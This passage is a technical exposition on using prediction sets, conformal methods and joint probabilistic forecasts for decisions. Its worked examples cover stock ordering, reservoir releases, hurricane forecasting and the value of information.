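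Both approaches assume that the action does not affect the outcome. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the max-min rule to cases such as insulin dosing, where each dose leads to a different glucose reading. The decision-maker then needs a separate prediction set for each dose and picks the dose whose set has the best worst case.

### Ordering stock from an interval

Suppose the shop from the previous section, where a missing unit costs 9 and a surplus unit 1, receives only an interval for its demand, from L to U. If it orders x, the worst cases are demand of U, which costs 9(U − x), and demand of L, which costs x − L. The max-min order makes the two equal:

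x = 0.9U + 0.1L

| Interval | Range | Max-min order | Highest cost if demand is in the range | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.5 to 113.5 | 110.8 | 24.3 | 47.9 |
| 90% | 67.1 to 132.9 | 126.3 | 59.2 | 35.1 |
| 99% | 48.5 to 151.5 | 141.2 | 92.7 | 42.6 |

With the 90% interval, the shop orders almost exactly the 125.6 units that minimize expected cost, but only because that level happens to suit its costs. The max-min rule ignores how likely each value inside the interval is and excludes every value outside it, so the choice of level has to make up for the missing probabilities. An 89% interval would give exactly 125.6 units. The clinic from the previous section, which pays 99 for each missing unit, would need a 98% interval. With the 90% interval, it would order 132.2 units and pay 77.4 on average, compared with 53.3 for the best order. Choosing the right level requires knowing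 the distribution, and a buyer who knows the distribution can calculate the best order without the interval.

When demand is skewed, the max-min order no longer matches the right order, even for the shop. Suppose demand is 90 or 110 with probability 47% each, and there is a 6% chance that a bulk order brings it to 300. The 90% interval with 5% in each tail runs from 90 to 300, and the max-min order is 279 units, at an expected cost of 179.6. The right order is still the 90% quantile, 110 units, at an expected cost of 112.0. If the chance of the bulk order were 4%, the upper end of the interval would drop to 110 and the max-min order to 108, but the right order would still be 110.

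The skewed case also shows why the equivalence theorem needs a well-chosen set. The values 90 and 110 alone have 94% coverage. A shop that uses them as its set orders 108 and can promise a cost of at most 18 with probability 94%. If it uses the interval from 90 to 300 instead, it can promise only that the cost will be at most 189.

### Outcomes outside the set

A 90% prediction interval does not limit how far outside it the outcome can fall. For example, suppose the reservoir holds 95 million cubic metres on the morning of day 4, and the 90% interval for inflow is 2 to 8 million. The max-min rule releases 3 million, just enough to avoid a spill if 8 million arrive. The rule does not account for the 5% chance that 13 million arrive, in which case 5 million would spill. Its expected penalty is 15.5, compared with 14 for releasing the maximum of 4 million.

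Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, derive a rule for people who have only a set but care about expected loss. They consider every distribution that puts at least 1 − α of its probability inside the set. For an action with worst loss L_in inside the set and L_out outside it, the highest expected loss under any of these distributions is

L_in + α × max(0, L_out − L_in)

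and the rule selects the action that makes this smallest. If 13 million is the largest possible inflow, releasing 3 million scores 3 + 0.1 × (253 − 3) = 28, and releasing 4 million scores 4 + 0.1 × (204 − 4) = 24. The rule therefore chooses the larger release, which is also the best one under the full distribution. It does need an upper limit on how bad things can get outside the set, which an ordinary interval does not supply.

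Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray test with the losses for serious mistakes multiplied by ten. As α grew, the losses from Risk-Averse Calibration rose sharply, while those from their method stayed stable. Their method also almost eliminated the worst mistakes. With the original losses, the two decision rules behaved nearly identically when applied to standard conformal sets. The choice of rule therefore matters mainly when α is not tiny and some outcome outside the set is disastrous. Even in the tenfold test, their method only came close to matching the average loss from acting on calibrated probabilities.

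### Good coverage from useless intervals

A forecaster can achieve exactly 90% coverage without giving any information about the outcome, by reporting the whole number line nine times in ten and an empty set the tenth time. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a forecaster among its baselines, as a check on what coverage figures can show.

The interval score closes this loophole by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u at level 1 − α and an outcome y, the score is

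(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

where the distance is zero if y is inside, and lower scores are better. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) traces it to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972). At the 90% level, every unit by which an interval misses costs 20. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 for width and saves 20 whenever the outcome lies above it, so it pays to raise u until the chance of a higher outcome is 1/20. The same holds for the lower end. A forecaster who wants a low score should therefore report the true 5% and 95% quantiles, which makes the score proper.

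Suppose four forecasters label their intervals for the shop's demand as 90% intervals:

| Reported range | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.1 to 132.9 | 90% | 65.8 | 82.5 |
| 86.5 to 113.5 | 50% | 27.0 | 146.3 |
| 48.5 to 151.5 | 99% | 103.0 | 104.3 |
| 0 to 1,000 in nine weeks of ten, exactly 100 in the tenth | 90% | 900.0 | 931.9 |

The last forecaster matches the first on coverage and has a score eleven times as high. (An infinite interval would make the average infinite. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) scores only the finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones separately, so readers have to look at both figures.)

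### Average coverage and dangerous cases

In the earlier reservoir example, inflow was high on 36 of 360 days. If a forecaster's intervals contain the inflow on all 324 ordinary days but on none of the 36 high-inflow days, their coverage is 90%. These intervals can be narrow and informative on most days and still fail on every day that could cause a flood. The interval score helps a little because it penalizes larger misses more, but it is also averaged over all days.

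*Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) repeats an example in which a doctor tells a patient that, given their age, family history and symptoms, their blood pressure should fall by 10 to 15 mmHg. Average coverage of 95% means that such statements are right for 95% of all patients taken together. They may be right much less often for people like this patient, who hears the statement as being about that group.

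Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual case and still give informative intervals. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (2024) states the theorem, due to Vovk (2012) and, in an earlier version, to Lei and Wasserman. If a method has 1 − α coverage at every input value under every distribution, then at any input value that has zero probability of occurring exactly, its interval must be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. Exact values of most continuous measurements, such as temperature, have zero probability. The forecaster has never seen a day with precisely today's weather, and without assumptions about how inflows on days with similar weather are related, past days put no limit on today's inflow.

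A workable compromise is to guarantee coverage within groups chosen in advance. The reservoir's forecaster could collect errors separately for the 60 days that looked stormy and the 300 that did not, and apply split conformal prediction to each group. Sixty errors are plenty for a 90% interval, but the groups that matter most for safety often have the least data. If only five past days resembled a hurricane, the 90% interval for the next such day would be the whole number line, because a finite interval requires at least nine errors.

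Designing sets for a decision can make uneven coverage worse. Risk-Averse Calibration distributes its total coverage across cases to raise the average guaranteed utility. It therefore gives up coverage where including one more outcome would lower the guaranteed utility most, and these may well be the dangerous cases. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage guarantees that hold only on average are often not enough in practice, and they extend their theory to guarantees within specified groups.

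### Are sets the right report for a decision?

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, question whether prediction sets are a good basis for decisions. Their main objection is that a set doesn't indicate which of its members are more credible, so someone who wants to minimize expected loss has no single correct way to use it.

In their example, three conditions A, B and C have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% set contains B and C. One reader might give A the remaining 5% and divide the 95% in proportion to the priors, which yields 63% for B and 32% for C. Another might rule out A and give B and C 50% each. The two readers could easily choose different treatments. Neither calculation is right in general, because average coverage does not justify either one. The correct probabilities depend on how often each condition occurs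 when this particular set appears. A doctor who knew those frequencies could use them directly and would not need the coverage guarantee.

They also object that the guarantee accounts only for information given to the model. A doctor who examines a patient may see things that the images don't show, and coverage could be far below 95% among the patients whom the doctor finds worrying. This is a real problem, but it isn't a reason to prefer probabilities to sets, because, as Hullman and colleagues point out, a model's calibrated probabilities can mislead a better-informed expert in the same way.

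Finally, the guarantee depends on calibration data that represent future cases. Conformal prediction corrects for the errors the model made on those data, but it does not give the doctor an estimate of how far off the model might be for a particular patient.

When the goal is a promised level of utility, defenders of sets have a good answer to the main objection, because the equivalence theorem shows that a well-designed set loses nothing. Hullman and colleagues accept that this kind of caution may be reasonable in medical diagnosis and treatment. For people who care about expected loss, Wang and Dobriban's rule at least gives a definite, if pessimistic, procedure.

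A defender can also say that the comparison is unfair because it compares real prediction sets with ideal probabilities. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed to calibrate a full distribution grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. Split conformal prediction, by contrast, can start with a few dozen errors. Hullman and colleagues add that a short list can save an expert from considering a thousand possibilities, and that the size of a set can be informative even when its coverage guarantee fails.

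These replies are strongest when the set was designed using a known user's utilities. They are much weaker when someone publishes one 90% interval for everybody, and the shop and clinic examples show how much users can lose by relying on such an interval. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one report could serve many cautious users with different utilities.

### When the data drift

Most series that people forecast over time are not exchangeable. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaces the assumption with feedback. It aims for a miss rate of α in the long run but uses a working rate αₜ on day t, and it changes the working rate after each outcome:

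αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the outcome on day t fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it slightly. Suppose the target is α = 0.1, the step size is 0.05 and a storm season begins:

| Day | Working miss rate | Interval | Result | Next day's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Miss | 0.055 |
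| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | Miss | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 99% | Miss | −0.035 |
| 4 | −0.035 | Whole number line | Hit | −0.030 |

Each hit raises the working rate by only 0.005, so the rate stays negative through day 10. As a result, the operator gets no usable interval for a week in the middle of the storm season.

Those infinite intervals are also what makes the guarantee work. They can't miss, so the working rate never falls below −γ, and by a similar argument it never rises above 1 + γ. Since every miss pushes the rate down by a fixed amount and every hit pushes it up, a rate that stays within limits forces misses and hits into the right proportion. For any sequence of outcomes at all, even one that an adversary picks, the share of misses over T days differs from α by at most

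(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This limit shrinks to zero slowly. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With a starting rate of 0.1, the limit is 181/T, so after a full year the guarantee still allows almost 60% of intervals to miss. Guaranteeing a share within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 days, or about 50 years. A step size of 0.05 shortens this to 1,900 days but makes the intervals vary more from day to day.

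The guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular day. With the smaller step size, starting from 0.1, the interval becomes infinite only after 23 misses in a row, so every interval in a three-week flood could be wrong without violating the guarantee. A forecaster who ignores the data can satisfy the same kind of guarantee. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives the example of a forecaster who uses the widest possible interval for the first 90% of days and the narrowest for the rest. To rule out such forecasters, the paper proposes also requiring low regret, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best fixed interval size.

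Adaptive conformal inference performed much better in tests than its worst case. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over moving two-year windows. Coverage strayed from 90% only about as much as it would by chance. They present four stocks for which a version with a fixed rate clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election, predicting vote totals in about 3,000 counties from east to west. The fixed version's coverage fell sharply whenever the count moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed close to 90%.

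The adaptive version's coverage swung much further from the target when Gibbs and Candès used the plain error in volatility as the score instead of the error relative to the forecast. They also prove that coverage will be close to the target at most time steps if the data drift slowly, but only under a simplified model of the drift. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), criticizes the earlier theory's assumption of a fixed collection of past errors, because drifting data call for recalibration on recent errors. The method also requires each outcome to be known before the next forecast. That suits daily river flow, but a hospital may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

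### Adjusting the decision directly

Misses don't all matter equally. An interval that is too narrow for a quiet day harms nobody, yet adaptive conformal inference reacts to it exactly as it would to a missed flood. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same kind of feedback to the decision and do without the interval. A single number λ sets how bold the decisions are, and after each one the system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and updates:

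λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ)

where ε is the average loss that the user will tolerate and η is a step size. In one of their simulations, λ is the speed of a conveyor belt and the loss is the share of items that a robot fails to grasp. With a tolerance of 5% and η = 0.1, a belt at speed 0.500 slows to 0.495 after a round with 10% failures, and returns to 0.500 after a round with none. Over 1,000 simulated runs, this controller kept average failures within 5%, while two standard learning algorithms exceeded it.

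In another test, a simulated robot moved through real recordings of pedestrians. One planner used adaptive conformal inference to draw regions around people, then avoided those regions. It took 25 to 27 seconds and collided with someone at every step size. When the forecast for one pedestrian was wrong, even one far away, the regions grew and blocked the robot's path, and people sometimes walked into the stationary robot. Lekeufack and colleagues' controller, which adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, took 16 to 20 seconds and avoided collisions at three of four step sizes. At the smallest step size, it adapted too slowly and the robot hit someone. These results come from a single scene, so they are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for estimating the risk of collision.

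The guarantee requires that a safe setting exists. There must be a value λ_safe such that if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is within the tolerance. The average loss after t steps is then at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t

A forecaster can always make a prediction interval safe by widening it to the whole number line, but a decision may have no safe option. A reservoir holding 95 million cubic metres will spill if 13 million more arrive, however cautious the operator is that morning, so safety depends on releases made days earlier. The controller also adjusts only in response to past losses, and its guarantee covers only their average. That is acceptable for dropped items on a conveyor belt, but for collisions or floods, a user would have to define the loss so that it rises well before the disaster. The robot's loss did this by measuring its distance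 from the nearest person.

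## Uncertainty about a whole future path

Whether a reservoir spills on Thursday depends partly on how much water flowed in from Monday to Wednesday, so its operator needs to know how several days' inflows combine. This requires a joint prediction, which covers several days together, including how they depend on each other. Prediction intervals for each day are marginal predictions, each about one day alone, so even correct ones do not provide this information.

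Suppose a larger reservoir must keep its gates shut for seven days while engineers repair the channel below. Each day's inflow follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50 million cubic metres and a standard deviation of 10 million, which gives a 90% interval from 33.6 to 66.4 million. The reservoir has room for 410 million, 60 million more than the expected total of 350 million. The operator can release water before the gates close to make more room. The penalties are the same as before, 1 per million cubic metres released and 50 per million spilled.

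If the seven days are independent, their variances of 100 each add up to 700, so the total has a standard deviation of √700, or about 26.5. If the days are perfectly correlated, so that one unusually wet day means all seven are equally wet, their standard deviations of 10 each add up to 70. Releasing another million is worth its cost as long as the chance of a spill is above 1 in 50.

| | Independent days | Days that move together |
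|---|---|---|
| Chance that the total exceeds 410 | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Best extra release | 0 | 84 |
| Expected penalty with no extra release | 5 | 380 |
| Expected penalty after releasing 84 | 84 | 110 |

The seven daily intervals are the same in both columns. An operator who treats the days as independent when they move together incurs more than three times the necessary penalty, and one who treats them as moving together when they are independent wastes 84 million cubic metres.

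Real rivers fall between these extremes. The variance of the week's total is the sum of the daily variances plus twice the covariance of each of the 21 pairs of days. With a correlation of only 0.3 between any two days, the variance rises from 700 to 1,960. The chance that the total exceeds 410 is then about 9%, and the operator should release 31 million.

Dependence between days can also reduce the risk. Suppose a power station at the dam needs extra staff whenever inflow changes by more than 20 million from one day to the next. The chance of this is 16% each night if the days are independent and zero if they move together. Widening the daily intervals can't make up for missing information about dependence, because some users need more caution and others, like the power station, need less.

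### Bands that cover the whole week

If a seven-day forecast gives a 90% interval for each day and misses are independent across days, all seven intervals contain their outcomes with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The probability rises to 90% if the intervals always miss together, and falls to its minimum of 30% if no two ever miss in the same forecast.

A path-wide band is a set of daily ranges that contains the entire week with a stated probability. The simplest construction splits the allowed 10% chance of a miss equally among the seven days. Each day then gets a 98.6% interval, from 25.5 to 74.5, and the whole week stays inside with at least 90% probability, however the days depend on one another.

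A forecaster with simulated weeks can often make the band narrower. For each simulated week, the forecaster records the largest daily deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and finds the value that 90% of the weeks stay below. This value is 2.43 for independent days and 1.64 for days that move together. Split conformal prediction does the same with real weeks, using the largest standardized error in each past week as its score. Ten past weeks therefore give only ten scores, although they contain seventy days.

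A band still doesn't show which weeks inside it are plausible. An operator who prepares for the upper edge on all seven days makes room for 521 million and releases 111 million, more than the best release in either column of the table. A 90% interval for the weekly total is more useful for this decision. It runs from 306 to 394 million if the days are independent and from 235 to 465 million if they move together. The forecaster can calculate it from simulated weeks or calibrate it on past weekly totals. It doesn't help the power station, which needs to know about day-to-day changes.

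### What a good joint prediction guarantees

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with no time order. A film service recommends two of four films to a viewer and aims to include at least one the viewer will enjoy. The viewer is equally likely to be either of two types.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that type A enjoys it | 100% | 0% | 73% | 50% |
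| Chance that type B enjoys it | 0% | 100% | 50% | 73% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 62% | 62% |

If the service ranks the films by their averages, it picks films 3 and 4, and a viewer of either type then has a 13.5% chance of enjoying neither. Films 1 and 2 are almost certain to include one that the viewer likes. The service can find this pair only by jointly predicting whether the viewer will like each film, because a viewer who dislikes film 1 will like film 2.

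Their most general result concerns any decision whose reward depends on the next τ outcomes, Y. Let P̄ be the joint distribution of those outcomes that perfect reasoning from the training data would give, and let P̂ be the model's joint distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is the average of log(P̄/P̂) when outcomes follow P̄, which is the model's extra logarithmic penalty for not being perfect. Let d be its expected value. If the reward r(a, Y) always lies between 0 and 1, and the action â maximizes the expected reward under P̂, then

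E[r(â, Y)] ≥ maxₐ E[r(a, Y)] − √(2d)

A divergence of 0.005 therefore reduces expected reward by at most 0.1, whatever the decision. Accurate marginal predictions do not guarantee a similarly small loss. Suppose the reservoir's forecaster gets all seven daily distributions exactly right but assumes the days are independent, when the true correlation between any two days is 0.3. The divergence is zero for each day but 0.56 for the whole week. √(2d) is then about 1.05, which is more than the entire range of the reward, so the bound gives no useful limit on the loss.

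Under this result, a small joint error is enough for good decisions, but not every decision needs one. A shop that orders for a single week, for example, can do without it. Nobody can calculate d without knowing P̄, but test data do give the model's average logarithmic penalty on whole sequences, and Wen and colleagues point out that this ranks models in the same order as d.

They also prove that joint predictions matter even to a forecaster judged only on one-step-ahead predictions. Their theorem covers a model that updates its parameters after each observation, using only the old parameters and the new data. For the model's total error over the remaining steps to stay within ε, its parameters must retain all but at most ε of the information that past data hold about the remaining outcomes jointly. For example, once Monday's inflow y₁ is known, the right forecast for Tuesday's inflow y₂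 is p(y₁, y₂)/p(y₁), which a model can't work out if it never stored the dependence between the two days.

### Methods that differ only on joint predictions

In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) examined whether common ways of adding uncertainty to neural networks produce good joint predictions. They generated artificial yes-or-no problems from randomly drawn networks, trained each method on between 1 and 1,000 examples, and measured how far its predictions diverged from the true probabilities, both for single cases and for ten cases at once.

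The methods included a plain network, an ensemble of networks with different random starting points, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. A fourth method, called ensemble+, adds a fixed random function to each member of an ensemble so that the members' predictions still differ where there is little data. Langevin sampling, which required the most computation, draws many settings of a network's weights according to how well they fit the data and prior assumptions.

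| Method | Accuracy | Error on one case | Error on ten cases jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble+ | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The plain network and ensemble+ perform equally well on single cases, but ensemble+ has 26% lower error than the plain network on ten cases together. The ordinary ensemble and dropout, two of the most popular methods, are barely better than the plain network, which treats the ten cases as independent.

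Osband and colleagues then had the methods choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. They left out Langevin sampling because it was too slow. Over 50,000 steps, the reward a method missed was closely related to its error on joint predictions but not significantly related to its error on single cases. Joint predictions help because they can distinguish ignorance, which trying an action would reduce, from chance. The ranking on joint predictions held up when the researchers changed the size and type of the networks that generated the data. All the problems were artificial, though, and the joint predictions were about unrelated inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how well any method captures the dependence between consecutive days.

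### Three ways to extend a forecast

Many forecasting networks predict a block of steps, such as 64 hours, in a single pass. To forecast further ahead, a forecaster has to run the network repeatedly (a rollout) and choose what to feed back into it. *Beyond Accuracy: Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2026; not the retail study with the same main title) describes three ways to do this.

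The method that needs the least computation feeds a point prediction, usually the mean or median, back into the network as if it were an observation. TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt do this by default. Suppose a river's level changes each day by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and a network models this correctly but predicts only one day per pass. After seven days the level has a standard deviation of 26.5 centimetres. The network's seventh forecast still has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, because the sixth day's prediction was fed in as if it were exact. Its 90% interval therefore contains the true level only 47% of the time.

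Moirai 2.0 uses branching, which feeds several quantiles back into the network. The network predicts nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, for every step in a block. It then runs nine times, each time with a different one of those quantiles added to the history. This yields 81 values for every step of the next block, which the method reduces to nine quantiles before continuing.

Branching carries some uncertainty forward, but it drops everything beyond the 10% and 90% quantiles. In the river example, these quantiles should be 18.1 centimetres either side of the starting level on the second day. Branching puts them at 13.7 centimetres, so its stated 80% interval contains the level only 67% of the time. With longer blocks, each branch also assumes that every step in the block is at the same quantile, so a wet week would have to be equally unusual on each day.

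The third method feeds random draws back into the model, as in the rollouts of the first section, and each run gives one sampled trajectory. The model Toto works this way, and Adler and colleagues used 100 trajectories in their tests. For the river, this method gives the correct spread apart from sampling error, but it takes 100 runs per block, compared with nine for branching and one for point feedback.

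Adler and colleagues cite earlier evidence that point feedback significantly harms probabilistic forecasts. They compare the other two methods, sampled trajectories and branching, over 256 steps on reviews, retail sales, glucose and crime data. Every model that fed back its own output was overconfident over this many steps. Sampled trajectories were generally better calibrated than branching for the same block length. With blocks of 16 or 32 steps, branching intervals with stated levels from 20% to 80% often fell short of their stated coverage by more than 15 percentage points on average.

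Longer blocks sharply reduced the overconfidence because they need fewer rounds of feedback. TiRex and YingLong, two models that can reach 256 steps without any feedback, tended to be even better calibrated and needed much less computation. Adler and colleagues recommend that future work prioritize such models.

That recommendation is sound for forecasting one distant day. It is less helpful for the reservoir with closed gates, because these tests measure calibration at each step separately. Quantiles for single steps leave out the dependence between steps. Adler and colleagues note that sampling doesn't restore it, because such models treat the steps within a block as independent given the past, and that the next block then starts from a distorted history. If one block covers the operator's whole week, sampling from it would give a 1.2% chance of a spill even if the days really moved together.

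### Overconfidence at the first step

Predicting one step at a time avoids the problem of independent blocks, but the simulated futures can still be badly miscalibrated. In *A Monte Carlo Framework for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Sequence Prediction*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to simulate what follows a given image. Five datasets recorded people playing Atari games, and the networks simulated the player's next actions. A sixth, artificial dataset paired images of faces with simulated courses of health, made up of the states healthy, ill and dead.

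The researchers trained the networks to minimize the usual logarithmic score at each step, then estimated probabilities by counting simulated sequences. These probabilities were too extreme, especially near the beginning of the sequence. The researchers also constructed 90% intervals for the time until an event, such as the player's next score. That time depends on the whole path, so the intervals test how well the networks model the dependence between steps as well as the individual steps. Coverage was below 50% in all but one case, and the intervals did not widen for more distant events.

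The miscalibration at the start and the overconfidence that Adler and colleagues found at long range probably have different sources, which would explain why the findings seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues attribute the early miscalibration to overfitting, in which a network becomes too certain because it has partly memorized its training examples. The forecasting models start out fairly well calibrated and lose uncertainty through feedback.

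The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

Σᵢ [ −log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) + λᵢ‖zᵢ‖ ]

Here x is the image and zᵢ is the list of raw scores that the network converts into probabilities at step i. Larger scores give more extreme probabilities. With two options, scores of 3 and −3 give the first a probability of 99.8%, while 1 and −1 give it 88%. The weight λᵢ sets how strongly to discourage large scores at step i. Searching every combination of weights would be impossible, so Yang and colleagues choose the first three one at a time on separate validation data, use a single shared weight for a limited number of further steps, and set the rest to zero.

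Correcting the start also improved later steps. In the game H.E.R.O., a penalty on the first six actions, which span 0.2 seconds, improved calibration up to about the 150th action, five seconds in. Average calibration error fell in all six datasets, for example from 5.6 to 1.5 percentage points in the game Bank Heist and from 15.0 to 7.6 in the health data. A penalty with the same weight at every step was less effective in five datasets and more effective in H.E.R.O. The coverage of the 90% intervals rose to between 69% and 92%, but point predictions of event times became less accurate. Because coverage was still as low as 69%, a user would have to check simulated futures against real ones even after this correction.

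### A weather model trained on one place at a time

A global weather forecast for a single moment contains 87 million numbers, and a probabilistic forecast has to capture how they depend on one another. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's functional generative network (FGN). FGN's training loss scores each variable at each location separately, yet the model produces realistic weather maps.

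The loss is the continuous ranked probability score from the first section, which training estimates from two sampled forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and the observed value y:

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The first part of the loss rewards forecasts close to the truth, and the second rewards spread. Neither part connects one location with another, so, as Alet and colleagues acknowledge, a separate model for every location could minimize the loss and miss all spatial dependence.

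The connection arises because FGN draws just 32 random numbers for each six-hour step and feeds them into normalization layers throughout the network, where they change how it processes the entire globe. All differences between two forecasts from the same network and the same starting weather come from these numbers. FGN feeds the sampled weather back in to forecast the next step, and continues for 15 days. To represent uncertainty about the model itself, the forecasters divide the simulated futures equally among four separately trained networks.

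A simple example shows why this helps but guarantees nothing. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 50% chance of rain, and the model uses one coin flip to decide the weather in both. It can make both towns wet on heads and both dry on tails, or it can use the coin to choose which town is wet and leave the other dry. Each town's score is the same either way. But a network that applies the same calculations everywhere will tend to respond to the coin the same way in places with similar conditions. Alet and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they describe as speculation.

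FGN scored better on weather from 2023 than GenCast, Google DeepMind's earlier model, which learns the joint distribution of each next step directly. At single locations, FGN's score was better for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, by 6.5% on average. The improvement was 8.7% for averages over regions between 120 and 3,828 kilometres wide, which depend on how neighbouring places vary together, and 7.5% for the highest value within a region. For wind speed, which combines two predicted variables, it was 4.8%. A version with one network and no training on multi-step forecasts still beat GenCast on almost every measure, so the joint structure does not come from the additional training stages.

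Some of the model's humidity maps show faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal grid, possibly because 32 random numbers constrain the output too tightly. One of the trained networks produced unstable long forecasts, and the researchers replaced it after inspecting a year of output. The tests of joint structure cover dependence across space and between variables, but a reservoir operator would want a similar test on rainfall totals over several days.

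The US National Hurricane Center worked with a cyclone version of the approach during the 2025 hurricane season, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). On storms from 2023 and 2024, the cyclone version's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In August 2026, Google DeepMind released the weights of this version and of WeatherNext 2, a global model that Google's developer documentation describes as based on the FGN architecture.

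The system produced 50 simulated futures at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The larger number makes rare outcomes more likely to appear. A scenario with a 1% chance is absent from 50 independent simulations 61% of the time, but appears about ten times in 1,000. Google DeepMind mentions sudden strengthening, like Hurricane Melissa's before it struck Jamaica in 2025, as the kind of event that larger sets can capture.

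*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the model had predicted that season's storm tracks more accurately than any other public model and more accurately than the Hurricane Center's official forecasts. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how, in October, the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, when conventional models pointed to Louisiana. It predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the center's own blend of several models, and the center still bases its official forecasts on such a blend.

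These comparisons mostly score a single predicted track or strength against what happened. They are strong evidence that the model is accurate, but they don't show whether a scenario that appears in 10 of 1,000 simulated futures occurs about 1% of the time. Checking that takes many more storms than a single season has.

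## Ignorance, chance and learning from one's own actions

Two coins can have the same forecast for the next toss and still require different decisions. The first coin is fair, and the player knows it. The second always lands the same way, but the player does not know which way and considers heads and tails equally likely. Both coins therefore have a 50% forecast for heads. The uncertainty is aleatoric for the fair coin and epistemic for the second, because a single toss would show the player how the second coin always lands.

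Suppose the player has ten turns, and on each turn can either toss a coin, which pays 1 for heads and nothing for tails, or take a safe payment of 0.6. The fair coin pays 0.5 a toss on average whatever has happened before, so it is never worth choosing. The unknown coin also pays 0.5 on average the first time, but after that toss the player knows how it will land on every later turn. If it lands heads, the player keeps tossing it and ends with 10. If it lands tails, the player takes the safe payment on the other nine turns and ends with 5.4. Tossing the unknown coin first therefore pays 7.7 on average, compared with 6.0 for taking the safe payment on all ten turns.

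The gain comes from the value of information, which is the increase in expected payoff from seeing an observation z before choosing a plan a:

value of information = E[maxₐ E(payoff of a | z)] − maxₐ E(payoff of a)

Over the nine turns after the first toss, the best plan yields 7.2 on average for a player who knows how the coin lands and 5.4 for one who does not, so the information adds 1.8. The first toss yields 0.5 instead of 0.6, a loss of 0.1, so the net gain is 1.7.

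If the safe payment were 1 instead of 0.6, the player would be just as ignorant about the second coin but would have no reason to toss it. The disagreement measure from the first section gives this coin 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty in both cases, so it cannot show on its own whether an observation is worth making.

Several observations can also be useful together when one alone would not be. Suppose a third coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, with equal probability. One heads raises the forecast for the next toss to only 58%, which still makes tossing worse than taking the safe payment. One toss therefore can't change the decision, and a player who considered only what the next toss could reveal would never start. Two heads in a row raise the forecast to 64%. With 100 turns, a player who stops tossing if either of the first two tosses is tails, and otherwise continues, earns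 0.97 more on average than the safe payments.

### Ignorance without a list of parameters

A Bayesian statistician would describe the unknown coin by a parameter, its rate of heads, and assign a probability to each possible value. A neural sequence model usually has no such parameter. Its epistemic uncertainty shows in how its later predictions depend on earlier outcomes. Adding an imagined heads to each coin's history leaves a good model's probability of heads on the next toss at 50% for the fair coin but moves it to 100% for the unknown coin.

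Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, use a similar pair of coins and trace the idea to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. His theorem states that an endless exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first drew a hidden parameter, then drew each outcome independently given its value. The whole sequence determines the parameter, just as a coin's long-run share of heads gives its probability of heads. Uncertainty about the parameter is therefore the same as uncertainty about unseen outcomes.

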